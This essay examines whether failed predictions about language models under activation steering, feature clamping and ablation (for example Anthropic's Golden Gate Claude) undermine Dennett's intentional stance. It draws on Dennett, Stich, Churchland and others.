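# Are predictions under internal intervention a fair test of the intentional stance?

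## The intentional stance and the ways of intervening inside a language model

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set it out in 1971, with a chess-playing computer as his main example, and people now routinely treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in the same way. Researchers can also change a language model's internal activity directly while it runs and see what it writes next, which people rarely do with a human acquaintance or a chess opponent.

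The best-known case dates from May 2024. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had found a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that when they held this pattern at ten times its highest recorded level, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Claude would usually answer the question "what is your physical form?" by saying that it was an AI model and had none. In the exchange Anthropic published, the altered Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself".

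Within days, Anthropic let anyone talk to the altered model on its website for 24 hours as a research demonstration. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, even when it wasn't relevant. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and when users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge.

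Someone predicting Claude in the ordinary way, as an assistant that wants to be useful and knows roughly what $10 buys, would have expected it to suggest lunch or a paperback, and would have been wrong. This error might count against the idea that Claude has beliefs and desires worth attributing, or it might be no more damaging than our inability to predict from a friend's opinions and wishes what the friend will do after a brain injury.

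### The three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. A player who knows the program can work out its response to any move by following the program's instructions. This player is taking the design stance, which means predicting what a system will do from what its parts are meant to do, assuming they do it. An engineer reading a radio's wiring diagram takes the same stance, as does anyone who expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour shown on its dial.

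The player could also, in principle, ignore the program and start from the physical state of the machine, tracing the effects of each keystroke through the circuits to the typed reply. Dennett called this the physical stance. He thought it pointless for a chess computer because there are so many variables. People mostly use it when something has broken, for example to predict that a computer full of flood water will not work. Dennett held that malfunctions can be predicted only from this stance.

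The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the code. An opponent could only work out the best move available to the computer and expect it to play that one. This is the intentional stance. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so that the machine tends to pick the rational move. Dennett's forecaster asks what it would be most rational for the computer to do, given its goals, its constraints (in chess, the rules and the starting position) and its information about the state of play. A computer with false information about the board will choose badly, and the stance predicts the bad choice.

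Dennett thought it was then a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires. He did not much mind whether anyone took that step. A player who prefers the terms "information store" and "goal specifications" will make the same calculations and reach the same predictions.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in *True Believers*. The forecaster first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the forecaster predicts that the agent will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. It presumably believes that the cat and the cheese are there, and it wants to eat and stay alive, so we can predict that it will go right without knowing anything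 about its brain.

Dennett's rule for assigning beliefs is to attribute to a system the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system acquired it, such as a lie it was told or a trick of the light.

The success of such predictions matters a great deal because Dennett also claimed in the 1981 essay that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, there is no separate fact about belief hidden in the machinery that the predictions could be evidence of. A long run of failures would therefore leave no basis for attributing beliefs to the system. A single failure matters little, because when a prediction about a person goes wrong, we first suppose that the person had not heard or seen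 something, or wanted something else more than we thought, and we question their rationality only later. Dennett also warned that what he called short-circuits could falsify these predictions in ways the stance cannot foresee, and defenders of the stance rely heavily on this remark.

### The stance and language models in ordinary use

Dennett was writing about chess computers, mice and people, and others have since applied his argument to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats the stance as often helpful for these models but harder to apply to them than to humans or animals. A few lines of context can change what a model appears to believe, and a model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role in it.

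Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide direct evidence that the stance still works, at least for a narrow class of problems. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings. The cases concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, or whether one condition of a social science experiment would have the higher average. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some about the probability of the event and others about decisions, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet at stated odds. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the answers they had held back.

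A single number can in principle encode any behavior whatever if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder kept the rule simple. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where z is the inferred belief, a_j is the model's answer to question j, and logit(p) stands for log(p/(1−p)). The chance of a given choice can then only rise or only fall as the belief grows stronger, as one would expect of an agent with settled preferences. With the highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would manage half. Weaker models did much worse. These are decisions about one unknown fact with two possible values, and the study concerns beliefs far more than desires. Still, it gives the stance a record of success that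 an intervention could then spoil. Smolin and Wilder changed only what the models read.

### Activations and how to change them

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They vary with the text, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed in training that determine what each layer computes.

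A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space, meaning that the activations lie further along a particular direction when the text concerns a particular concept. Such a direction is called a feature. An internal intervention changes the activations or the weights directly, rather than changing the text. Three kinds are common, and all of them can be used to change the activations along a direction.

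Activation steering is the simplest. If v is the list of activations at some layer and d is the direction for a concept, the researcher replaces v by

$$v + m \cdot d$$

and lets the later layers carry on from there. The number m is the steering strength. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, the method leaves the model's parameters as they were, so the original model returns as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector.

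The direction d usually comes from a comparison of averages. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the recipe. Collect one set of texts D_c that express a concept c, for instance an interest in music, and a contrasting set D_c′ that do not. Run both through the model and record the activations a_ℓ(x) at layer ℓ on the last token of each text x. Then subtract one mean from the other:

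$$d = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x \in D_{c'}} a_\ell(x)$$

What the two sets have in common tends to cancel, leaving the average difference between them. This includes accidental differences, for example if the music texts happen to be longer or more cheerful. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the method that used a single pair of prompts. Using many pairs gives accidental differences less weight. Bigelow and colleagues concede that nobody knows precisely why adding such a vector works as well as it does.

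The effect of steering depends on its strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports steering a model toward various personas and traits at strengths from 1 to 20. The trait showed most clearly at moderate strengths and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily, nearly to zero at the top of the range. A prediction about a steered model should therefore include the steering strength.

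The Golden Gate experiment used clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed value whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues got their features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they trained on the activations of the first. It has two layers. One maps the activations onto a much larger set of units, and the other tries to rebuild the original activations from those units. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes the use of many units at once, so the network learns to describe each state with a few units out of a vast stock. The largest autoencoder in the study had about 34 million, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Each unit has its own direction in the space of activations, and the copy is a weighted sum of these directions:

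$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here f_i(x) is how active unit i is, w_i is its direction, and b is a constant. The copy accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the researchers kept the unexplained remainder unchanged.

To clamp unit i they replaced f_i(x) with a chosen value k, at every token and for every input. Since nothing else in the sum changes, the new activations are

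$$x' = x + (k - f_i(x))\, w_i$$

which is steering with an adjustable strength. When the text has nothing to do with bridges, f_i(x) is zero and the model receives the full push. When the text already mentions the bridge, the push is smaller, and the feature ends up at the same level either way.

Researchers named the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" by reading the texts that activated it. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and it responded to descriptions in many languages and to photographs, although the autoencoder had only ever processed activations from text. It responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist sights. The researchers then clamped the feature in conversations where it would normally have been inactive. Such experiments generally needed values above the feature's natural maximum. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they were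 raising one feature alone, while ordinary text would raise several related features together. They mostly kept the values within ten times the natural maximum, positive or negative. At around a hundred times, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

Within the workable range, the results could be surprisingly orderly. The same team found a feature that responded to functions that add numbers. They clamped it to five times its maximum and gave the model code that multiplies 1 by 2. The model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its two inputs. Templeton and colleagues described the model as "tricked" into believing that it had been asked to add, a turn of phrase they did not argue for.

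Autoencoders are no longer the only source of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons can describe its activity with as few active parts as autoencoder features do. A feature's label is also not enough to establish what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and look similar on the usual measures. When researchers suppressed one of them, the model called grass red, but suppressing the other made no difference.

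The last method is ablation, in which a researcher suppresses something inside the model to see what changes. The target may be a component, often an attention head, which is one of the units in each layer that move information between tokens. The researcher sets the head's contribution to zero and measures performance again. This is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way of writing the code that fails to isolate the intended head because it applies the zeros after the layer has mixed its heads. A researcher can also replace the component's output with something other than zeros. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) considers both ablation and mean patching, which replaces the output with its average over inputs from the opposite condition of the experiment.

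The target may also be a direction. If h is the list of activations and w is a direction of length one, the researcher computes

$$h' = h - \alpha (w \cdot h)\, w$$

The product w · h measures how far h extends along w, and when α equals 1 the formula removes that part entirely and leaves the rest of h unchanged. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses a version that sends the altered activations straight to the model's output stage, so no other layer processes them. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction linked to capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer, at three points in every layer so that no later layer can add it back.

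Even this targeted removal unintentionally changed how the models answered the opening question. To check whether any disturbance would change the behavior, the researchers also removed a direction that had failed their earlier checks. A forecaster also has to distinguish an intervention's specific effects from general damage. Predicting that a damaged model will do worse takes little insight, much less than predicting that it will now stand by its answers.

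### How a prompt differs

Anyone could have made Claude talk about the bridge by typing a request, but Anthropic stressed that in its demonstration it had not asked the model to play-act, attached hidden instructions to each conversation, or trained the model further.

Every prompt changes a model's activations, so changing them cannot be what distinguishes an internal intervention from a prompt. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying out an unrelated sentence. Claude copied the sentence while "bridge" and "California" appeared in what Anthropic calls the J-Space, a part of the model's internal activity that the company interprets as showing what Claude is thinking but not saying. As in 2024, something related to the bridge was active inside the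 model during a task that had nothing to do with bridges, but this time it was active because Claude had read an instruction.

For the intentional stance, an instruction differs from clamping because the model has been exposed to the instruction. The forecaster can reason that Claude now believes the user wants it to think about the bridge, wants to do as the user asks, and will therefore have the bridge on its mind. Clamping gives the forecaster no such grounds for attributing new beliefs or desires. Suppose we clamp the feature in one of two copies of Claude 3 Sonnet and ask both how to spend $10. Both have read the same words and had the same training, so under Dennett's rule the forecaster must attribute the same beliefs and desires to both and predict the same answer. They give different answers, so the prediction is wrong about at least one of them.

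A forecaster who had seen a few of the altered replies, or who knew the label of the clamped feature, could revise the attribution and make better predictions. In the second case, it is unclear whether the credit would belong to the stance or to the researchers who found the feature.

### The question and three answers to it

Suppose a forecaster attributes beliefs and desires to a model and predicts its behavior well when no one intervenes on it. A researcher then changes the model's activations or weights but leaves the text unchanged, and the forecaster's next prediction fails. Does this failure count against the attribution?

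If the intentional stance fails to predict what a model does under internal intervention, the failure could be read in a weaker or a stronger sense. It might show only that the altered model lacks the beliefs and desires in question while the alteration lasts, which few people would find troubling. On the stronger reading, it casts doubt on the original attribution, because a forecaster who understood what drives the model would have been able to predict something about its behavior when those drivers change. Mechanistic prediction, which works from a model's internal components and activations, is at least meant to cover such cases.

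One position is that failed predictions under intervention do not count against the intentional stance, because the stance is only meant to predict systems that work as designed and respond to the information they receive. On this view, clamping a feature takes a model outside those conditions, much as a lesion takes a person outside everyday psychology. Critics reply that this restriction protects the stance from failure, because if its defenders can exclude every awkward case, it can no longer lose to a rival theory that is tested on those cases. A third position is that the answer depends on the intervention, because a forecaster can predict the effects of some interventions in mental terms. Bigelow and colleagues do this when they treat steering as a change in how strongly a model believes in a concept before it weighs the evidence in the prompt.

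## The case that such interventions lie outside what the stance claims

An alarm clock set for seven probably won't ring on time if someone has pumped it full of liquid helium. Dennett uses this example in *True Believers* to show that the design stance predicts only designed behavior, so we have to revert to the physical stance to predict what the frozen clock will do. We would not conclude from its failure to ring that we had misread the dial. Defenders of the intentional stance want to say the same about a language model whose activations a researcher has altered. Someone who wrongly predicts what the model will do may still have been right about what it believed and wanted.

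### Where Dennett drew the limits

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett treats each added assumption as another way for a prediction to go wrong. The intentional stance assumes good design as well as working parts, so a weakness in the design can defeat its predictions even when nothing in the machine is broken. He goes further about short-circuits, calling the failures they cause "in principle unpredictable from this stance".

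*Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981), which includes the essay "Mechanism and Responsibility", shows how we give up these assumptions one at a time when making a prediction. Someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. We work it out on paper and say yes. If he then says that his wife, who is no mathematician, designed the calculator, we need to see her blueprints. If he says that he has just dropped it, we need to know what state it is in. At each step we stop relying on an assumption because it begs the question, but we do not declare it false, since even the dropped calculator may be in perfect order. Similarly, a researcher who turns to mechanistic prediction for a steered model has not thereby denied that the model has beliefs.

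The defense gets the most help from a sentence in the same essay, where Dennett writes that the presuppositions of intentional explanation "put prediction of lapses in principle beyond its scope", whereas a mechanistic forecaster can in principle predict any lapse that is not truly random. But just before this, he says that mechanistic predictions can "put the lie to intentional predictions" when a system falls short of rationality, whether through weak design or physical breakdown. Someone using the intentional stance therefore still makes a prediction about the damaged system, and it is false. By Dennett's own account, the stance would do worse than a mechanistic forecast at predicting what Claude 3 Sonnet would say with its bridge feature clamped. The limit on scope can protect only the attribution of beliefs and desires, since the false prediction can be blamed on the assumption that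 the system was working normally.

### Information and short-circuits

If you creep up behind someone and yell "Flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but he will not have done as you asked. Dennett uses this case to distinguish two ways an input can affect behavior. It can work as information, which the person takes in and responds to based on his beliefs and desires. Or it can work by short-circuit, without the intricate causal path that would justify explaining the behavior by reasons. The shout reaches the man through his ears and contains a request, but its meaning does not cause the flinch.

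Dennett drew the distinction to decide when people are responsible for what they do. Applying it to language models extends it beyond that purpose, and the results differ for the three kinds of influence relevant here.

A prompt normally works as information, even when it is dishonest. Dennett says that duping a man with a forged document exploits his intentional system without tampering with it, and a model that acts on a false statement in its prompt is in the same position. But some sensory input does not work as information. Dennett also imagines a mad scientist who discovers that flashing the letters of the alphabet at a man at a certain speed will make him believe that Mao is God. The counterpart for a language model would be a string of meaningless characters that made it answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The string would be part of the text, but it would short-circuit the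 model rather than inform it. The distinction between informing a model and short-circuiting it therefore does not exactly match the distinction between changing its text and changing its activations.

A steering vector adds nothing to what the model has read, so by this test its effect begins with a short-circuit. Unlike the shout, which arrives through the normal input route and triggers a reflex, the vector bypasses that route, but the later layers then process the altered activations with the same machinery that they apply to ordinary text. The model's subsequent behavior might even be reasonable, given the change. Dennett allows for something like this in people. He finds cases difficult when an interference changes what someone does by changing his beliefs and desires, as when a neurosurgeon rewires a patient. He also doubts that a surgeon could simply implant a belief, such as a man's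 belief that he has a brother in Cleveland. For the question of scope, it is enough that nobody could have predicted the change from what the patient previously knew and wanted.

Ablation supplies no information either. Zeroing the output of an attention head removes part of the mechanism, and a forecaster has to examine the mechanism to predict the result. Yet some ablations do not look like damage. If removing the capitulation direction described earlier makes a model stand by its correct answers more often, then a forecaster who expects a rational agent to keep a well-founded belief will predict the model better after the ablation. Dennett makes a similar point about an imaginary operation that makes hardened criminals believe in honesty. He says a delicate enough surgeon might leave their rationality intact or even improve it. An influence can therefore be a short-circuit without being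 a breakdown, and the defense has to cover both.

### The argument in steps

Nobody in this literature sets the argument out formally for language models, but Dennett's remarks support the following version.

1. A forecaster who takes the intentional stance works out what it would be rational for a system to do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation.
2. This procedure assumes that the system is working properly and that whatever changes its behavior does so by giving it information.
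3. A researcher who steers, clamps or ablates a model without changing its text alters its behavior by some means other than information, and may also stop part of it from working.
4. If a prediction fails when one of its assumptions is false, the failure is no reason to withdraw the attribution on which the forecaster based it.
5. So a failed prediction about a model under internal intervention is no reason to withdraw the beliefs and desires that the forecaster attributed to it beforehand.

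The first two premises describe Dennett's procedure, and a critic may think it a poor one but can hardly deny that it is his. The third depends on whether we can say what counts as information, and as working properly, for a trained model. The fourth matters most, because it is false for many claims. A claim about an inner cause has consequences for what will happen when someone interferes with that cause. A doctor who blames a patient's limp on knee pain, for example, should expect the limp to ease if someone numbs the knee, even though the diagnosis assumed a knee with normal feeling.

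Dennett could accept the fourth premise because he did not think that attributing a belief was a claim of this kind. In *Brainstorms*, he says that x believes that snow is white just in case x "can be predictively attributed" that belief. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critical paper from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) recalls an example that illustrates this. Mary is a person, and Ruth and Sally are robots. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like. Sally's program gives the same outputs as Ruth's for the same inputs but uses a different computational strategy. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well.

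Now suppose a technician disables one component in each robot. Because the two programs work differently, the robots may well go wrong in different ways, and no list of Mary's beliefs and desires would tell us how. If the same attribution fits two systems that respond differently to tampering, it cannot commit anyone to a particular prediction about tampering. This seems to me the best available support for the fourth premise. It applies to language models with little adjustment, since two models could give the same answers and have very different activations.

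Stich rejects this view of belief. He takes beliefs to be functional states that help to cause behavior, so that if the brain turned out to lack the right organization, there would be no beliefs. In a published reply to him, Dennett had conceded that some discoveries could upset our view of people as believers, for instance that some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich pointed out that such puppets would be as predictable as anyone else and should therefore count as believers by Dennett's own standard. If the discovery would matter, then calling people believers does imply something about what is inside them. It may not imply much, though, because the claim that nobody else is controlling them is far weaker than any claim about which direction in a model's activations carries a given belief.

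### Predictions that can fail

Dennett published the limits of the intentional stance in 1971. If a defender had drawn them only after seeing which predictions failed, the stance would be worthless. A forecaster can usually apply the limits before seeing a result, because a researcher knows in advance whether she will edit the prompt or clamp a feature. The string of meaningless characters is harder to classify in advance, since we might recognize it as a short-circuit only from its effect.

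Within these limits, the stance gives definite predictions that could turn out wrong. Dennett offered to bet money that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. That bet is fairly safe, but he also described cases in which the stance disagrees with the behaviorism of B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict bodily responses from physical stimuli without mentioning beliefs. Suppose we train a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and then move the bar an inch farther away. If the training had linked a stimulus to a set of bodily motions, the mouse would take four steps and jab at the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it would expect a fifth step.

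In another of Dennett's thought experiments, we reward a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures and then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. Someone using the intentional stance predicts he will choose the line that looks longer. So the stance can be used to predict mistakes, provided they come from misleading information.

The intentional stance can also fail tests that fall within its scope. Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, describes a wasp that drags a paralyzed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, and she does the same if it is moved again. Dennett accepts that this interference shows her apparent good sense to be a rigid routine.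 The argument about scope does not excuse this failure, because the experimenter changed only the wasp's surroundings, not her nervous system. The same would apply to a language model that dropped an apparently firm preference whenever someone listed the options in a different order.

Training also gives us a positive reason to expect the predictions to hold within the limits and not beyond them. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks what entitles us to predict that an animal we have seen run, swim and climb for food will now dig for it. He answers that evolution may have equipped the animal with many mechanisms because they get food, or that the animal may have learned from experience which movements work. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is training. A model that training has made helpful across a vast range of texts will probably be helpful with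 a new one. But ordinary training includes no episodes in which someone clamps a feature, so it gives us no comparable reason to expect the model to pursue the same ends when a feature is clamped.

### Stich's objection from irrationality

Dennett weakens his sentence about lapses considerably in a footnote. He admits there that in practice we do predict lapses in mental terms, with remarks such as "You watch! He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". He says these predictions rest on "loose-jointed" generalizations from experience of human frailty, and that if those generalizations were given rigorous support, they would become predictions from the design or physical stance.

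Stich thought this got everyday psychology wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy values quarters at 23 cents or means to cheat him. Similarly, we see no paradox in explaining a spacecraft's spin by saying that the astronaut forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid visible through the window. If belief-desire explanation applied only to ideally rational agents, we would have to give up such explanations, along with the psychological research on how people reason badly. Stich quotes the sentence about lapses as evidence that Dennett was committed to this result, and complains that, according to the footnote, the research can aim for nothing better than loose-jointed hypotheses.

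Stich agreed that belief-desire explanation breaks down somewhere. To show where, he invented two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data entailed that the operation was dangerous, but seeing this required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. We can easily describe Oscar as someone who believed the data and missed what followed from it. Otto has memorized the rule that a flashing red light means evacuate. He sees the light, is paying attention, and does nothing, and afterward he says that evacuating never occurred to him. In Otto's case, we start looking for a hidden motive. Stich explains that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, not with an ideal. We can therefore make sense of familiar kinds of irrationality, and we struggle only with failures that we cannot imagine committing.

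Dennett answered, in a passage Stich quotes, that we all use generalizations learned from experience to correct predictions made from pure concepts of rationality, and do not predict our neighbors from those concepts alone "like mad Leibnizians." But he insisted that these corrections are added to a framework about what people ought to believe and do. He had already explained in *Intentional Systems* why he did not want to build the errors into the framework itself. He imagines a population of poor chess players who average three unnoticed illegal moves per game. We would say that they play chess and break its rules, not that they play a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" permitting three illegal moves.

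The analogy works well for what chess requires and less well for predicting chess players. Dennett says that to predict what these people do, we must stop talking about chess moves and talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board. But someone who has watched them for a month might predict that a certain player will move his knight like a bishop when he is short of time, which is a prediction about chess. If experience can correct intentional predictions, as Dennett grants, then only a forecaster who has no experience of such lapses cannot predict them.

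This narrows the defense of the stance for language models. A forecaster who knew only the unaltered Claude had no reason to expect its answer about the $10. But after a dozen such replies, anyone could predict that the next one would mention the bridge, as they could with a friend who had a fixation. The defense can account for the first failed prediction, but it is less convincing for each later one. Stich was writing about people, but his account would draw the boundary in a different place from Dennett's. On his account, we could explain a model fixated on a bridge by its beliefs and desires, because it is odd in a way we recognize, but we could not do the same for a model that repeats one token forever, as Claude 3 Sonnet might at extreme settings.

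Strander reads Dennett as holding that rationality comes in degrees, so a system that misses some relevant considerations can still be rational enough for the stance to work. Researchers can raise the steering strength gradually, and Dennett's account doesn't specify the strength at which a model falls outside the stance's scope.

### What counts as a malfunction in a trained model

The other difficulty concerns the assumption that the system is working properly. In another essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett describes two people, Jones and Smith, who find a machine that reads holes in a paper tape. Jones concludes that it extracts square roots and that it misreads the tape if you tip it on its side. Smith concludes that it detects symmetries in the pattern of holes and that tipping it is one way to give it input. They agree about every motion the machine will make but disagree about which motions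 are faults. Dennett denies that asking the designer would settle the matter, because he thinks the designer's private intentions don't fix any objective fact about the machine. On his view, if Smith buys it and uses it to classify symmetries, it is a symmetry classifier.

If this is right, it applies to information as well as malfunction, because the same event can be input to one machine and interference to another. Dennett's example is a device badly disrupted by sudden accelerations. It may be a computer unfit for airplanes, or an inertial guidance system, for which accelerations are the input. A vector added to a model's activations could likewise be interference or a control, depending on what the model was built or is used to do.

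Deciding what counts as proper functioning is especially hard for a trained model. Its engineers chose the architecture, the data and the training objective, but they did not assign a function to each direction in its activations. We might say that the model works properly when it predicts text well, when it is a helpful assistant, or when it does whatever the company running it wants at the time. By the last standard, the clamped Claude worked properly during Anthropic's demonstration, since the company wanted a model that kept bringing up the bridge. Dennett allowed for something similar in 1971, when he noted that if a manufacturer designs a product to fail after a certain time, the failure is in one sense part of its proper functioning.

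Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) find two versions of the design stance in Dennett's work. One also requires taking the intentional stance toward a designer, so whether Claude is malfunctioning would depend on what Anthropic intended. The other doesn't rely on a designer's intentions, but it needs some other standard for what counts as a malfunction.

Bennett imagines an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes snaps up a windblown bit of bark. Dennett would appeal to evolution to show that the bark was a mistake, but Bennett thinks we can tell from the animal's other behavior. If it has several ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies and took the bark for one. By the same reasoning, we could tell from the unaltered Claude's many sensible answers about money that the bridge toll was a departure from its usual aims, whatever its makers intended.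 We could not tell from those answers whether the cause was a clamped feature or a standing weakness in the model, but in an experiment the researcher already knows, because she set the clamp herself.

Defenders therefore do not need a general theory of what a language model is for. They can define normal conditions as those in which the forecaster built up a record of success. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this means its trained weights responding to text, and defenders can specify these conditions before the experiment begins. However, this definition excludes steering only if the forecaster's record was built without it. If a company sold a model with a steering vector permanently switched on, and a forecaster learned to predict that model well from its beliefs and desires, the vector would be part of the model's normal working, and a defender could no longer use it to excuse a failed prediction.

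## The case that the restriction protects the stance from failure

A defender of the intentional stance can fairly restrict it to normal conditions if those conditions are settled before the experiment. Critics can accept this and still object that the stance now covers too little for its good record to be much evidence for it, because a theory used only where we already expect it to work will seldom fail.

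### Churchland's list and the reply to it

This objection is older than language models. The philosopher Paul Churchland raised it in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) against folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. He treats this practice as an empirical theory with rough laws, such as that someone who fears that something is true wants it to be false. On his view, we accept that other people have minds because this hypothesis predicts their behavior better than its competitors do. We should therefore count its failures as well as its successes.

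Churchland's list of failures begins with "the nature and dynamics of mental illness, the faculty of creative imagination" and differences in intelligence. It also includes sleep, which takes up a third of our lives and whose purpose we don't know, and our ability to catch a fly ball on the run or hit a moving car with a snowball. He adds how we construct a three-dimensional image from two slightly different flat ones, perceptual illusions, and the speed with which memory finds what is relevant. He considers learning an especially hard case because infants have to learn how to form and store beliefs in the first place, so we can't explain that learning as the forming and storing of beliefs.

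Churchland conceded that failures on this scale did not yet show folk psychology to be false. But he thought they showed it to be superficial, and he suspected that it owed its success to "selective application and forced interpretation". He also described its history as a retreat. People once attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon, and made sacrifices to placate them. We now literally attribute such states only to people and the higher animals, and he thought we explain people hardly any better than Sophocles did. A defender of the intentional stance who excludes steered language models could be retreating again, although the stance had expanded when people began applying it to language models.

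Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, objected to drawing up such a list in advance, because we need to know a good deal about a subject before we can judge which phenomena a theory of it should explain. People used to demand that theories of optics account for facts we now assign to the physiology and psychology of vision, and this held optics back. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to explain why metals are shiny and ductile by the same factors that explain how they form compounds, and critics complained when Lavoisier's theory dealt only with compounds. Likewise, the explanation of sleep or muscular coordination may be very different from the explanation of why people act as they do. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have built detailed theories of vision, memory and learning from concepts much like belief and desire, so folk psychology may help explain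 more of these subjects than the list suggests.

The reply is less convincing for interventions. Sleeping and catching fly balls differ in kind from the actions that folk psychology mainly explains, but answering a question about spending $10 does not. Claude 3 Sonnet's suggestion to drive across the bridge and pay the toll was the kind of output a forecaster had been predicting all along, and only its cause, a clamped feature, was unusual. An expert in optics doesn't have to explain why the moon looks bigger near the horizon, but she does have to say where light will go when someone grinds a lens to a new shape. Clamping a feature is like grinding the lens if the beliefs we attributed to the model are part of the process that produces its answer.

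The examples from the history of science should also make defenders less confident about where the boundary lies. Chemists could not have known in advance that the shininess of metals was a separate subject. Researchers only partly understand language models, so nobody is well placed to say in advance that the effects of steering are a separate subject.

Horgan and Woodward do not protect folk psychology the way Dennett does, either. They complain that he treats beliefs as fictions useful for calculation, a view that makes beliefs compatible with virtually anything neuroscience might discover. They think beliefs and desires cause actions, so they should expect interference with those causes to affect the actions.

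### Limits set before and after a failure

A forecaster who excluded clamped models only after reading Claude's answer about the toll would be making an excuse. Dennett's limits are not an excuse of this kind, because he set them in 1971, long before Claude existed.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, also set a limit well in advance. Her autonomy condition requires that a subject's behavior not result from an outside agent's manipulation of its motor and speech organs. She imagines a robot that Martian scientists operate by remote control, much like Dennett's puppets, and a hypnotist who makes someone kill. The subject's own beliefs and desires don't cause the behavior in either case, and she expects a court would not convict the hypnotized killer of murder.

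Egan's condition would plainly rule out cases where a researcher chose each word of a language model's output. Whether it rules out steering is less clear, because the vector enters partway through and the later layers still compute the answer. If an outside agent directly controlled all of a subject's behavior, Egan would conclude that the subject was not a believer, however predictable it was, whereas Dennett's limit is supposed to leave the attribution of beliefs in place.

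A restriction set in advance should also apply to successes. Anyone who has excluded ablation can't count it in the stance's favor if ablating a model's capitulation direction makes the model keep its correct answers more often. Otherwise the restriction would be the selective application that Churchland complained about.

Even a legitimate limit on a theory's scope is a disadvantage when the theory has a rival. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give a standard for comparing theories that they expect most people to accept. We should prefer a new theory if it predicts more accurately and explains better over a broader range of phenomena, and fits at least as well with what we know in neighboring fields. By this standard, we should prefer a mechanistic account that predicted both steered and unsteered models better than the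 stance predicts unsteered ones, even if the stance had never failed within its limits.

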